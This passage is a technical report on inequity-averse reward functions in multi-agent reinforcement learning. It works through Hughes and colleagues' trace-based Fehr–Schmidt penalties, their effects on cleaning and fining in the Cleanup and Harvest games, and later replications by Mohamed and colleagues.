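This is the Fehr–Schmidt function, except that the penalties depend on differences between traces instead of payoffs. The first term is still the agent's own reward at this step. An agent therefore receives the reward for an apple once, but is penalized over many steps for the lead it creates.

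The formula above corrects a misprint. In the preprint, the last term subtracts agent $j$'s trace from agent $j$'s trace, which would make the penalty for being ahead zero or meaningless. The conference version has the same error. Hughes and colleagues almost certainly meant $e_i - e_j$, because the states and actions in brackets in that term belong to agent $i$ first and agent $j$ second, so only a subscript is wrong. The one-shot formula earlier in the paper also has this order, and Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) use $e_i - e_j$ when they restate the method in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. The theoretical argument in the 2018 appendix also swaps $\alpha$ and $\beta$, using $\alpha$ for the penalty for being ahead and $\beta$ for the penalty for being behind.

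### One step of training

At the start of each step, an agent receives an image of the 15 by 15 cells around it, with three colour values per cell, and a list of all five agents' traces. In one method, described by Yang and colleagues, convolutional and fully connected layers process the image, and the network combines their output with the list of traces halfway through.

The agents need to see the traces because the penalties depend on what everyone earned over the last few dozen steps, which the picture does not show. Without the traces, two situations that look identical to an agent could carry very different penalties, and the critic would have trouble predicting either. The traces also mean that the agents get extra information as well as a different reward. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, only the inequity-averse agents received the traces, so any difference from ordinary learners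 could be partly due to the extra information. The method also assumes that somebody can read every agent's reward, an assumption Mohamed and colleagues try to avoid.

All five agents then act at once. The game moves to its next state and gives the agents their extrinsic rewards, and the traces can then be updated. In the invented example below, agent A eats an apple while D and E, who have received no reward recently, clean the river. The decay factor is 0.9405. The last two columns each give the subjective reward $u$ with only one of the penalties applied.

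| Agent | Old trace | Extrinsic reward | New trace | $u$ with $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0.05$ | $u$ with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.88 | −0.06 | −1.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.02 | −3.60 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −7.13 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −7.13 |

In the first case, A leads the other four agents by 1.00, 1.94, 2.88 and 2.88, a total of 8.70. Multiplying this total by $0.05/4$ gives a penalty of 0.11, and A's reward is the apple's value minus this penalty. B also receives a small penalty, although it did nothing at this step, because it is still ahead of C, D and E.

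The last column uses the $\alpha$ that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. A cleaner loses 7.13, about the value of seven apples, in a single step while a neighbour eats one. D's action at that step did not cause the loss, and the learning algorithm has to learn this from experience.

The actor-critic learner computes the advantage from $u$ as it would from any other reward. The critic learns to predict future values of $u$, so its predictions include penalties as well as apples. A's old lead over D and E would have led to a penalty even if A had not eaten, and a well-trained critic's predictions already include that penalty. The advantage therefore reflects only the effect of this apple, which is a gain of 1 now and slightly larger penalties over the next few dozen steps. If the agent updates its policy before those steps are over, it uses the critic's estimate for the remaining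 ones.

In the 2018 set-up, each agent's 24 copies go through this cycle separately, each with its own traces. Each copy computes an update to the agent's network and sends it without waiting for the others, which is why A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) is called "asynchronous".

### How large the penalties are

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a $\beta$ of 0.05, well below the average of 0.33 for people in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. Such a small value can still matter because these agents are penalized for a lead at every step until it fades, while people in a one-shot game are penalized only once. The calculations in this part follow from the formula and are not in the 2018 paper.

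Suppose an agent is level with everyone, eats one apple, and nobody earns anything afterwards. It pays $\beta$ at the first step, $\beta\gamma\lambda$ at the second, $\beta(\gamma\lambda)^2$ at the third, and so on. In total, a lead of one apple over everyone costs

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, this is about 0.84 at a decay of 0.9405 and 2.0 at a decay of 0.975, so the penalties cancel most of the apple's value in the first case and amount to twice its value in the second. The second case combines Yang and colleagues' weight with Wang and colleagues' decay. Neither paper used this pairing, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the decay, which is only a smoothing parameter.

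Discounting reduces the total penalty slightly, because later penalties count for less. Discounted to the moment of eating, the total is $\beta/(1-\gamma^2\lambda)$, which is 0.73 for the first agent and 1.44 for the second. The second agent would still do better to leave the apple on the tree.

The penalty also depends on how many others the agent is ahead of. The next table shows the net value of one more apple in a group of five, before discounting, for $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The values hold if the order of the agents stays the same while the trace fades.

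| Others the agent is ahead of | Decay 0.9405 | Decay 0.975 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.37 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.16 | −1.00 |

The poorest agent values an apple in full, and the richest values it least. Comparing rewards at single steps could not produce this effect. With the longer memory, an agent ahead of two others gains nothing from eating an apple, and an agent ahead of more than two loses by eating it.

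Fehr and Schmidt ruled out a $\beta$ of 1 or more, at which someone would throw away a dollar to shrink their lead. With traces, an agent reaches this point at $\beta = 1-\gamma\lambda$, which is about 0.06 for the shorter memory and 0.025 for the longer one. A $\beta$ of 0.05 is therefore just under the limit for the shorter memory and twice the limit for the longer one. Using the human average of 0.33 directly in the reward would subtract about 5.5 apples' worth of reward for each apple of lead at the shorter memory. Dividing by $1-\gamma\lambda$ gives a rough sense of scale but not an exact conversion, because traces fade over time, unlike final payoffs.

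The same multiplier of about 17 applies to $\alpha$. An agent with $\alpha = 5$ that falls one apple behind everyone loses 84 in total, more than the fining beam takes from its target. Fines also enter the traces. If five agents are level and one is fined 50, each of the others is then far ahead of it. With $\beta = 0.05$ and the shorter memory, this reduces each bystander's total reward by about 10.5, even though the bystanders neither gained anything nor fired.

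The penalties that trained agents incur do not show how strong the incentive is. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) gives agents an intrinsic penalty modelled on inequity aversion but tied to reputation. Once learning has converged, this penalty is always small compared with the extrinsic reward. An effective deterrent would produce the same result, because agents that have learned to avoid a penalty seldom incur it.

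### Three games with buttons

Hughes and colleagues tested whether the extended formula still produces the behaviour the original was meant to explain. They built three small games modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to split a sum of money. Two agents sit in separate rooms, collect apples worth 1 each, and can affect each other only through a button. The episode ends when all the apples are gone.

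- In Dictate apples, all the apples start in the left room. The left agent can press a button that moves every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room.
- In Give apples, both rooms have apples, but the left one has twice as many. The left agent can press a button that adds apples to the right room and leaves its own supply unchanged.
- In Take apples, the left room again has twice as many. The right agent can press a button that removes all the uneaten apples from the left room, and it gets none of them.

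A self-interested agent has no reason to press any of these buttons, and the ordinary A3C agents did not press them. Agents penalised for being ahead pressed significantly more often in Give and Dictate, even though pressing in Dictate could only lower their own extrinsic reward. Agents penalised for being behind pressed in Take, destroying a richer neighbour's apples for no material gain.

Give and Take are easy tests because pressing does not reduce the agent's own reward. In the one-shot formula, any positive $\beta$ therefore favours giving as long as the gift does not push the other agent too far ahead, and any positive $\alpha$ favours taking once the left agent has eaten as much as the right one will get. In Dictate, an agent has to give up some of its own reward, and under the one-shot formula no agent with $\beta$ below 0.5 does so. The threshold is far lower with traces. Passing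 on an apple reduces the agent's own reward by 1 but closes the gap by 2, which lowers its penalties by $2\beta/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. With the shorter memory, this is worthwhile for an agent that is well ahead if its $\beta$ is above about 0.03. An agent with a very small weight can therefore be as generous as a person with a large one.

Hughes and colleagues present the results as consistent with experiments in which most people gave away between 10 and 50 per cent. The results do show some agents giving, but the linear formula's error in the dictator game concerns how much people give. Dictate could have tested this, because the left agent could produce any split by choosing when to press the button. However, the paper reports only how often agents pressed, not the shares they ended up with. The three games do show that, after the conversion, the penalty for being ahead still makes agents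 share and the penalty for being behind still makes them level down.

### Why this is not neutral reward shaping

Adding an intrinsic reward to speed up learning is an old technique called reward shaping, and it has a well-known danger. An agent rewarded for approaching a goal may learn to walk in circles, collecting the bonus again and again. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer picks a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state that says how promising it is, and adds

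$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over an episode, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs. If the potential is zero in the final state, all that remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. Potential-based shaping can therefore make good behaviour easier to find, but the policies that were optimal before are still optimal afterwards.

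Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011. Potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of the game unchanged, though it can affect which one the learners reach.

In Cleanup, for example, a designer could use the number of clean river cells as the potential. An agent would get a bonus when a cell became clean and lose it as waste returned. This might help agents discover what the cleaning beam does, but if free-riding was the best response before, it would still be the best response.

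The inequity penalties don't cancel in this way, because they depend on the level of inequality at every step. A shaping term built from the same traces would penalize an agent for widening a gap and reward it for closing the gap again, and the two would cancel out over the episode. Under the formula of Hughes and colleagues, the penalty is never offset, so an agent that stays ahead for longer loses more reward. As Mohamed and colleagues put it, such a reward is meant to change which policies are optimal, as every social preference does. In the simplest case, the Prisoner's Dilemma with $\beta \ge 0.4$, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

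Hughes and colleagues also claim that the penalties help with temporal credit assignment, the problem of learning which earlier action caused a later loss, because they arrive soon after an agent pulls ahead, long before the group suffers the damage. Neutral shaping could provide the same benefit. The inequity penalties also change the agents' incentives, so a higher collective return alone can't show whether the agents responded to new incentives or learned faster what was already in their interest.

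A reward that changes which policies are best can make agents behave worse. If no agent eats, all traces are zero and no agent is penalized. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a decay of 0.975, the first agent to eat an apple would lose more than it gained, so eating nothing is an equilibrium of the modified game even when apples are plentiful. Mohamed and colleagues saw something similar when they trained agents in Cleanup with the formula above. Under a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating and harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. Their explanation, which they did not test directly, is that eating gives an agent a large apparent lead over a cleaner, because the traces leave out the apples that the cleaner will soon be able to eat. For groups of three and of seven, they settled on a $\beta$ of only 0.03.

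## The penalty for being ahead and contribution to a public good

An agent in Cleanup that stays in the apple field while others clean the river gets further ahead with every apple it eats. If its $\beta$ is positive, a penalty for being ahead starts reducing its reward at the same step. The damage from neglecting the river comes much later, as waste builds up and everyone finds fewer apples. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues call inequity aversion an "early warning system". According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, this penalty was one of the first ways researchers found to get agents to cooperate in the game.

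### Why an agent that is ahead might clean

An agent can shrink its lead by eating less or by helping others eat more. Cleaning does both, because it takes the agent away from the apples and makes more of them grow for everyone else. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents quickly discover by trial and error that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce the penalty.

The size of this incentive follows from the reward formula. Take five agents with $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0.05$ and a trace decay of 0.9405. When an agent behind the leader eats an apple, the gap between the two narrows by 1. Over the following steps this saves the leader

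$$\frac{0.05/4}{1-0.9405} \approx 0.21.$$

For an agent ahead of all four others, eating an apple is worth only 0.16 after the penalty, which is less than it gains when another agent eats one.

The incentive to clean is much weaker for an agent in the middle. If it is ahead of two others and behind two, its own apple is worth 0.58, and an apple eaten by one of the other four is worth 0.11 on average. Cleaning therefore raises its reward only if the others gain more than five apples for each one it gives up. An agent that is ahead of nobody gains nothing when others eat, so the added reason to clean is strongest for the richest agents and absent for the poorest.

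Cleaning is probably not the fastest way to reduce the penalty. Traces fade quickly, so an agent that stops eating loses almost half its lead in ten steps, whether it walks to the river or stands still. The advantage of cleaning is that the agent can later go back to eating without pulling far ahead. In the earlier two-agent example, an agent that eats every ten steps keeps about 0.87 of each apple's value if the other eats equally often, and 0.16 if the other gets nothing.

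All this depends on the penalty continuing after the agent stops eating. *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same paper, has a different formula, which multiplies the traces by the current step's rewards. Under that formula, fines aside, an agent would be penalized for being ahead only at steps when it ate. It could escape the penalty by pausing its eating, and cleaning would not reduce the penalty further. Both versions describe the results in the same words, so the earlier formula was probably an error in the write-up.

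### The 2018 experiment

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents that all had the penalty for being ahead, and compared them with groups of ordinary A3C agents. The ordinary agents failed to find a good outcome for the group. In the groups with the penalty, two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the groups earned a high collective return without needing fines to cooperate.

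The paper plots collective return, the number of waste cells cleaned, and equality over the course of training. The text gives no final values and does not discuss the equality curve, so it establishes the direction of the effect on cleaning and return, but not its size. Equality is also hard to interpret here because agents that all earn almost nothing can score as highly as agents that share a large harvest.

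The penalty made the group more productive but did not make its members equal. Having two of five agents do the cleaning could still be fair if they also got their share of the apples. But when Mohamed and colleagues re-ran the method with five agents, the two lowest earners did at least 71 per cent of the cleaning, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split. The poorest agent earned about half the group's average.

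It is a little surprising that this division of labour lasts, because a cleaner that has fallen behind everyone has no penalty left to reduce. The incentive described above would lead it to stop and let a richer agent take over. A plausible explanation is that the penalty mainly changes the eaters' behaviour. They gain less from each extra apple, so they may leave more for the cleaners, who then have a selfish reason to keep the river clean. Hughes and colleagues do not report a test that would distinguish this explanation from their own.

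They do report that the penalty works only if enough of the group has it, because self-interested agents can exploit those that do.

### A smaller gain in Harvest

In Harvest, groups of five agents with the penalty did only slightly better than ordinary learners in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Hughes and colleagues argue that the penalty works better in Cleanup because cooperation there requires an agent to do something, which the penalty encourages. In Harvest an agent has to hold back, and they call the penalty a "noisy signal" for this because it depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes rapidly.

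Suppose one agent eats three apples from a dense patch, and another eats the last apple of a sparse one. The second agent does far more damage, because its patch cannot regrow, but the first is penalized for being ahead because it has the larger trace. If all five agents destroy the orchard at the same speed, they stay roughly level and receive almost no penalty.

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead has usually been eating while another agent cleaned, so the penalty falls on free riders more reliably than it does in Harvest. It still has some use in Harvest because it lowers the value of further apples to agents that have already eaten a lot, which may explain the small gain there.

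Randomness makes the signal worse. An agent can be ahead simply because apples happened to regrow near it, and the traces record the rewards agents received, not the rewards they could expect. Hughes and colleagues list this reliance on outcomes as a limitation of their method. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* makes the same criticism and compares expected future rewards instead.

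### The argument from the Schelling diagram

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for how the penalty can make cooperation worthwhile. They write the penalty's weight as $\alpha$ there, but this report uses $\beta$, as the rest of the paper does.

Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best policy over any sufficiently short period, whatever the others do. Suppose that over such a period a defector earns $d$ and a cooperator earns $c$, with $d > c$, however many others cooperate. The Schelling diagram is then two horizontal lines, with the defector's on top.

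The penalty leaves the cooperator's line where it is, because a cooperator is ahead of nobody. A defector is ahead of every cooperator by $d-c$. If $x$ of the other $N-1$ agents cooperate, its utility falls to

$$d - \beta\,\frac{x}{N-1}\,(d-c).$$

The defector's line now slopes downwards, since each additional cooperator is one more agent to be ahead of. Cooperating is better where this line lies below $c$. Subtracting $c$ from both sides and dividing by $d-c$ gives the condition

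$$\frac{x}{N-1} > \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

The share of cooperators among the other agents has to exceed 1 divided by the weight. The size of the gain from defecting cancels out, because a larger gain also creates a larger gap. For five agents with $d = 1$ and $c = 0$, the condition is as follows.

| Other agents cooperating | Weight needed for cooperation to pay | Defector's utility at a weight of 2 |
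|---|---|---|
| 0 | no weight is enough | 1 |
| 1 | above 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | above 2 | 0 |
| 3 | above 1.33 | −0.5 |
| 4 | above 1 | −1 |

A cooperator's utility is always 0 in this example. At a weight of 2, an agent is better off cooperating only if at least three of the other four do.

A weight of 1 or less is never enough, because the share of cooperators cannot exceed 1. Fehr and Schmidt required $\beta$ to be below 1, so nobody in their model would cooperate here. Their condition for the public goods game gives the same result if $\alpha = 0$ and a contribution returns nothing to the group ($m = 0$). People with a $\beta$ below 1 could sustain cooperation in their game because contributors got part of their contribution back immediately, whereas a cleaner in Cleanup has to wait.

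With reward traces, an agent is penalized for a lead at every step until the lead fades from the trace, so the weight in the condition becomes $\beta/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. For $\beta = 0.05$, the shorter memory gives a weight of 0.84, which is too low to meet the condition even if everyone else cooperates. The longer memory gives 2.0, which meets it once more than half of the others cooperate. The 2018 paper does not report the trace decay it used, so we cannot tell whether its agents were above the threshold.

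The penalty cannot start cooperation, however large its weight. A Cleanup episode begins with a saturated river, no apples and all traces at zero, so no agent is ahead and none is penalized. Some agent has to start cleaning for another reason. Untrained agents act more or less at random and will sometimes fire the cleaning beam by accident, which may be how cleaning begins. Hughes and colleagues add that agents also have to learn to defect. An agent that starts out cooperative may not switch if the gain from defecting is small and it is still bad at defecting. This could help preserve existing cooperation, but it does not explain how that cooperation began.

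The argument also cannot explain the experiment's outcome. With two cleaners in a group of five, each cleaner sees one other cleaner and each eater sees two. A penalty strong enough to keep the cleaners working is more than strong enough to make the eaters join them. The only stable outcomes in this model are that everyone cooperates or that nobody does.

In Cleanup, the benefit of another cleaner depends on how many agents are already cleaning. The first cleaners allow apples to grow, while another adds little once the river is clean. It can therefore be worthwhile for two agents to clean while the other three eat. A reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues was puzzled by its assumption that payoffs change linearly as more agents cooperate. In Cleanup, a straight line describes at best the first few steps after an agent changes its behaviour.

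### Delaying the penalty

If having two cleaners can benefit the cleaners themselves in the long run, the penalty might work partly by helping agents learn this. Hughes and colleagues tested whether timing matters by giving agents the same intrinsic reward later. In Cleanup, the delayed penalty no longer improved collective return. They concluded that improving temporal credit assignment is an important function of inequity aversion. Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues (2018) make this the central claim of *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas*, pointing to the long lag between free-riding and the harm it does to the group.

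A delay would matter much less to an agent that understood the game perfectly than to one still learning it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty that arrives 50 steps late still has 61 per cent of its value. The text of the 2018 paper does not give the length of the delay, but a moderate one would leave most of the incentive in place and make it much harder to learn from.

Suppose an agent eats for a while and then goes to the river to clean. The delayed penalty for eating arrives while it is cleaning. If the critic did not predict the loss, the advantage is negative, and the update makes cleaning less likely. The agents could see everyone's current traces, but with the delay these would no longer match the upcoming penalties, so the losses would have been harder for the critic to predict.

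The experiment is good evidence that the penalty must come soon after the behaviour it is meant to discourage. It is weaker evidence for the claim about credit assignment, because a long delay would spoil the effect whether agents clean to protect future apples or because being ahead now lowers their reward. A better control, which Hughes and colleagues do not report, would be potential-based shaping built from the same traces, since any cooperation it produced would have to come from better learning.

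Mohamed and colleagues also tested the penalty in a game called Escape Room, and their results give some evidence on the role of payoffs. At each step, every agent chooses to stay where it is, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls the lever gets a reward of −1. If at least half the agents pull at the same step, the door opens and everyone standing at it gets a reward of 10. An episode lasts at most five steps.

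An agent never gets anything back for pulling the lever, so even a better learner would find no long-term self-interest in doing it. Groups of five ordinary learners ended with a collective return of about zero. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the groups reached the maximum of 17. An agent that refuses to pull is ahead of those that gave up reward to pull, and it loses reward for this until the episode ends. In this game, the change in payoffs is enough to produce cooperation without better credit assignment.

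Mohamed and colleagues also tested a variant that compares agents but puts no penalty in the reward. When an agent is ahead of another, it updates its policy with less weight on its own advantage and more on an estimate of how well the other agent is doing. In Escape Room, these agents never cooperated. In Cleanup, they reached a collective return of 590, compared with 248 for ordinary learners and 964 for agents with the penalty in their reward.

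But the two methods differ in other ways. The variant estimates other agents' rewards instead of reading them, and an agent that learns from how others are doing is no longer purely self-interested. The gain in Cleanup is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent intervals for 590 and 248 overlap slightly. Even so, the results suggest that much of the penalty's effect comes from making agents worse off when they are ahead, as long as this happens soon enough for them to learn from it.

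## The penalty for being behind, fines and restraint in a commons

In Harvest, the penalty for being behind helped far more than the penalty for being ahead, though less directly. An agent that leaves apples on the trees while a neighbour strips a patch falls behind and loses reward. It can remove the gap by firing the fining beam, which takes 50 from the neighbour. If the neighbour learns that eating fast near this agent brings fines, it eats more slowly or goes elsewhere.

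The penalty gives the agent that has it no reason to hold back, so any restraint has to come from the agents that get fined. With $\alpha = 5$, five agents and a trace decay of 0.9405, each apple by which a rival is ahead reduces the agent's reward by 1.25 per step at first, and by about 21 in total by the time the gap has faded. An agent that is behind all four others therefore values its next apple at about 85, and each step it waits reduces its reward further.

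### What a hit changes

Suppose a rival has a trace of 4 and everyone else has a trace of 0, which means the rival has recently been eating about one apple every four steps. One of the others then fines the rival. The rival loses 50 reward, the agent that fined it loses 1, and both losses enter the traces. If all five agents have $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0$, the reward formula gives the figures below.

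| | Before the hit | After the hit |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's trace | 4 | −46 |
| Firing agent's trace | 0 | −1 |
| Each bystander's trace | 0 | 0 |
| Firing agent's penalty per step | 5 | 3.75 |
| Each bystander's penalty per step | 5 | 0 |
| Rival's penalty per step | 0 | 228.75 |

Firing once takes 1 from the agent's own reward and removes a penalty of 5 per step for being behind the rival, which would have added up to about 84 as the gap faded. But losing that 1 also puts the agent 1 behind each of the three bystanders, which adds a penalty of 3.75 per step. Its penalty therefore falls by only 1.25 per step, or 21 in total, so it ends up about 20 better off. If the agent is level with the bystanders before firing, it gains from firing only when the rival's lead exceeds a threshold slightly above 3. If it is at least 1 ahead of them, losing 1 does not put it behind them, and it gains about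 83.

The bystanders gain more than the agent that fires, since each of them is relieved of a penalty of 5 per step without giving up any reward. In this respect, punishment is itself a public good, and an inequity-averse agent would rather let another agent do the fining.

Firing benefits an agent even if the rival learns nothing from it. A rival that keeps eating at the same rate needs about 40 steps to overtake the firing agent again, and until then the firing agent receives no penalty for being behind. Fining is therefore much easier to learn than a strategy of deterrence, because the penalty stops at the same step as the shot. Misses carry no penalty, so the agent also loses little by experimenting with the beam.

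### Why a fined agent might fire back

A self-interested target loses only the fine, but a target with $\alpha = 5$ also incurs a penalty for falling far behind everyone else. In the example, this penalty is 228.75 at the first step and adds up to about 3,800 if nobody earns anything more.

This makes the fine a far stronger deterrent, but it also gives the target a strong motive to fire. Hitting any one of the others would lower the target's own penalty by more than 50 per step, over 40 times what the original shot saved. The formula doesn't depend on who fired first. Hitting a bystander would work slightly better than hitting the culprit, because the culprit's trace has already fallen by 1.

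If all five agents end up with one fine each, their traces are equal again and the inequity penalties disappear, but the group has lost the value of 255 apples. A single inequity-averse agent among self-interested ones cannot start such a chain, because its targets would only lose another 1 by retaliating.

### The 2018 results in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues found that groups with the penalty for being behind did better than ordinary learners in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Their improvement was much larger than that of groups with the penalty for being ahead. One averse agent in a group of five was enough to make the outcome sustainable, by fining the others.

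The improvement came with fines that put the paper's curve for collective return far below its curve for apples eaten. Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation "grossly inefficient". Each hit lowers the group's return by 51, so 20 hits in an episode would cancel the value of more than 1,000 apples.

The rise in apples eaten and in sustainability shows that the orchard lasted longer, but not that each agent learned to spare sparse patches. Agents that kept away from the one with the beam would also spread out, and fewer of them would then eat from the same patch. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) found that agents in a berry-gathering game could learn to keep others out by zapping them at close range. It also found that groups settled on a shared type of berry more thoroughly when the researchers disabled the beam. A useful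 test in Harvest would be to remove the averse agent after training and see whether the other four still leave apples uneaten.

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalty for being behind, as they had done with the other penalty in Cleanup. They concluded that the penalty has to coincide with over-harvesting for effective policing to develop. Learning to fine is much harder with a delay, because an agent that fires loses 1 unit of reward immediately, while its penalty shrinks only later, when it may be doing something else.

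This is good evidence that the averse agent needs quick feedback. It is weaker evidence about the agents that over-harvest, since the beam fines them at once whenever somebody fires it. Hughes and colleagues measured the delay's effect by counting apples eaten, which doesn't include fines. If the delayed penalty led to fewer shots, collective return could have fallen less than the number of apples eaten would suggest.

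### Why the penalty fails in Cleanup

In Cleanup, the penalty for being behind did not increase cooperation. Hughes and colleagues explain that a fine may push an agent to try something new but does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, an agent that stops what it was doing when fined has begun to cooperate, but in Cleanup, an agent that stops eating apples can stand still or move elsewhere without cleaning the river.

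The game's layout also makes policing harder. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* notes that the fining beam has a short range, like the cleaning beam. The cleaners have the best reason to fine others, but they have to leave the river to do it.

The reward formula suggests a further reason, which Hughes and colleagues do not discuss. A cleaner with $\alpha = 5$ loses about 21 in reward for every apple a richer agent eats, including apples its own cleaning allowed to grow. If it stops cleaning, the apples run out, the traces fade and the penalty disappears. The penalty therefore discourages the cleaning the group needs. Fehr and Schmidt's contributors stop contributing for the same reason when they cannot punish.

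### Who gets fined

The 2018 appendix also has a Schelling-diagram argument for this penalty. A defector again earns $d$ and a cooperator $c$, but $x$ is now the number of cooperators in the whole group of $N$. A cooperator is then behind the group's average by $(d-c)(1-x/N)$. Its utility falls by $\alpha_C$ times this gap, because it dislikes being behind. The argument assumes that cooperators respond with fines that fall mainly on defectors, which lowers a defector's payoff by $\alpha_D$ times the same gap:

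$$\tilde C = c - \alpha_C(d-c)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right), \qquad \tilde D = d - \alpha_D(d-c)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right).$$

(The appendix uses $\beta$ for both weights.) Cooperating pays better when $\tilde C > \tilde D$, which simplifies to

$$\frac{x}{N} < 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha_D - \alpha_C}.$$

Hughes and colleagues require only that $\alpha_D$ exceed $\alpha_C$. This condition is too weak, because the right-hand side is positive only if the difference is greater than 1. With a difference of 2, an agent does better by cooperating until half of the group cooperates, and with a difference of 5, until four-fifths do. Full cooperation is never stable in this model, because the gap closes and the fines stop. Some agents keep defecting and being fined, which at least fits the heavy losses in Harvest.

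The condition also helps explain why one averse agent can be enough. A self-interested agent has an $\alpha_C$ of zero, so moderate fines can make cooperation worthwhile, but an agent that strongly dislikes being behind has a large $\alpha_C$, and the fines have to hurt more to outweigh it.

All this depends on the fines reaching defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Agents may avoid the policing agent by cooperating, and policing agents may leave each other alone for fear of retaliation. Their argument includes no data on which agents were fined. The formula gives an agent a reason to fine whoever has a higher trace, which records income. Fines can therefore miss the agent that does the most damage, as the penalty for being ahead can. An agent that earned less per apple would have the same motive to fine richer neighbours, whatever they had done.

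The argument also assumes that policing develops. Hughes and colleagues say that it can develop when agents first learn to defect, as in Harvest, but not when they first learn to cooperate, as in Cleanup. This condition seems too strict, since agents in Cleanup do eventually learn to free-ride, and the cleaners then fall behind. Agents may also stop firing the beam before they discover a use for it. In the two-agent Cleanup experiments of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, untrained agents fired so often that returns began below zero, but agents of every kind, including inequity-averse ones, quickly learned not to punish each other.

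### A group that ended below zero

Mohamed and colleagues got a very different result in 2026 when they trained groups of inequity-averse agents in Commons Harvest, their version of the game, and calculated the penalties from the agents' true rewards. The groups had a mean collective return of −1,935, compared with 211 for ordinary learners. Only the beam can produce a negative return in this game, so Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the agents were firing at one another.

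The mean is taken over eight runs that differed widely. Its 95 per cent interval is plus or minus 4,576, which implies that one run ended near −15,500 and the other seven near zero. At a loss of 51 per hit, the bad run had about 300 hits in each 1,000-step episode, or somewhat fewer if the firing agent also lost 1 for each miss.

That one run is weak evidence against the penalty for being behind. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that estimate each other's rewards and gain when the others do well, with no penalty for being behind. Their mean was −1,604, plus or minus 4,721. If seven of their eight runs were similar, those averaged about 390 and the eighth ended near −15,600, almost exactly the same loss as in the run with the penalty. Training in this game may go wrong and produce constant firing under several kinds of social preference.

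The seven runs near zero are harder to dismiss. Ordinary learners ate about 30 apples each, while the averse agents earned almost nothing in any run. Mohamed and colleagues say that such agents "almost stop harvesting or fire at one another". If agents fire at anyone who gets ahead, and an averse agent loses thousands when hit, eating nothing is the safe choice. A strong penalty for being ahead can also stop agents from eating, as it did in Cleanup. It could explain these runs too, because Mohamed and colleagues do not state the weights they used in Harvest. They report that a version with estimated rewards and a weaker penalty for being behind kept harvesting. It reached 271, although its poorest agent got almost nothing.

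The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Hughes and colleagues | Mohamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 7 |
| Averse agents | one was enough | all 7 |
| Learning algorithm | A3C | PPO, another actor-critic method |
| View | 15 by 15 cells | whole map |
| Policy sees everyone's traces | yes | no |
| Weights | best results at $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 0.05$ | not stated for Harvest |

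The number of averse agents may be part of the explanation, because a chain of retaliation needs targets that are penalized for being behind, but it is unlikely to be all of it. According to the 2018 paper, the penalty works "even when only 1 out of 5 agents" has it, which implies that it also worked with more.

What the agents can see may matter at least as much. Without the traces, the policies of Mohamed and colleagues had only the image, which showed all other agents in the same colour. An agent lost reward for being behind but could tell who was ahead only by seeing another agent eat. Under those conditions it would be hard to learn to fine the leader and easy to learn to fire at everyone or avoid the situation.

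Group size affects the outcome. With nine agents, the mean for the averse groups fell to −12,818. But four other methods also ended far below zero at that size, including two in which agents gain from each other's success, so larger groups seem to make the beam dangerous in general. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a larger group gives each averse agent more others to fall behind, though they say they have not isolated this mechanism.

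They did not vary the number of averse agents, the access to traces or the learning algorithm separately in Harvest. They did test a 15 by 15 view, but the only inequity-averse agents they describe in that test used estimated rewards, and these did no better than ordinary learners. The most informative missing experiment would put one agent with $\alpha = 5$ among six self-interested ones and let it see the traces.

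A smaller test also failed to reproduce the benefit. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* trained pairs of agents in Harvest. The inequity-averse pair earned 0.43 per step and the self-interested pair 0.49, and both stripped the orchard. This was a single run with unstated weights, so the difference means little. The more informative result is that the self-interested agents had an equality score of 0.99 while they destroyed the resource. The ordinary learners of Mohamed and colleagues were also nearly equal, with the poorest agent averaging 28 apples against a group average of 30. Agents with such similar rewards have little reason to fine anyone. Averages over whole episodes can hide short-lived leads, but the penalty works best once at least one agent is already holding back.

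### Fines among people

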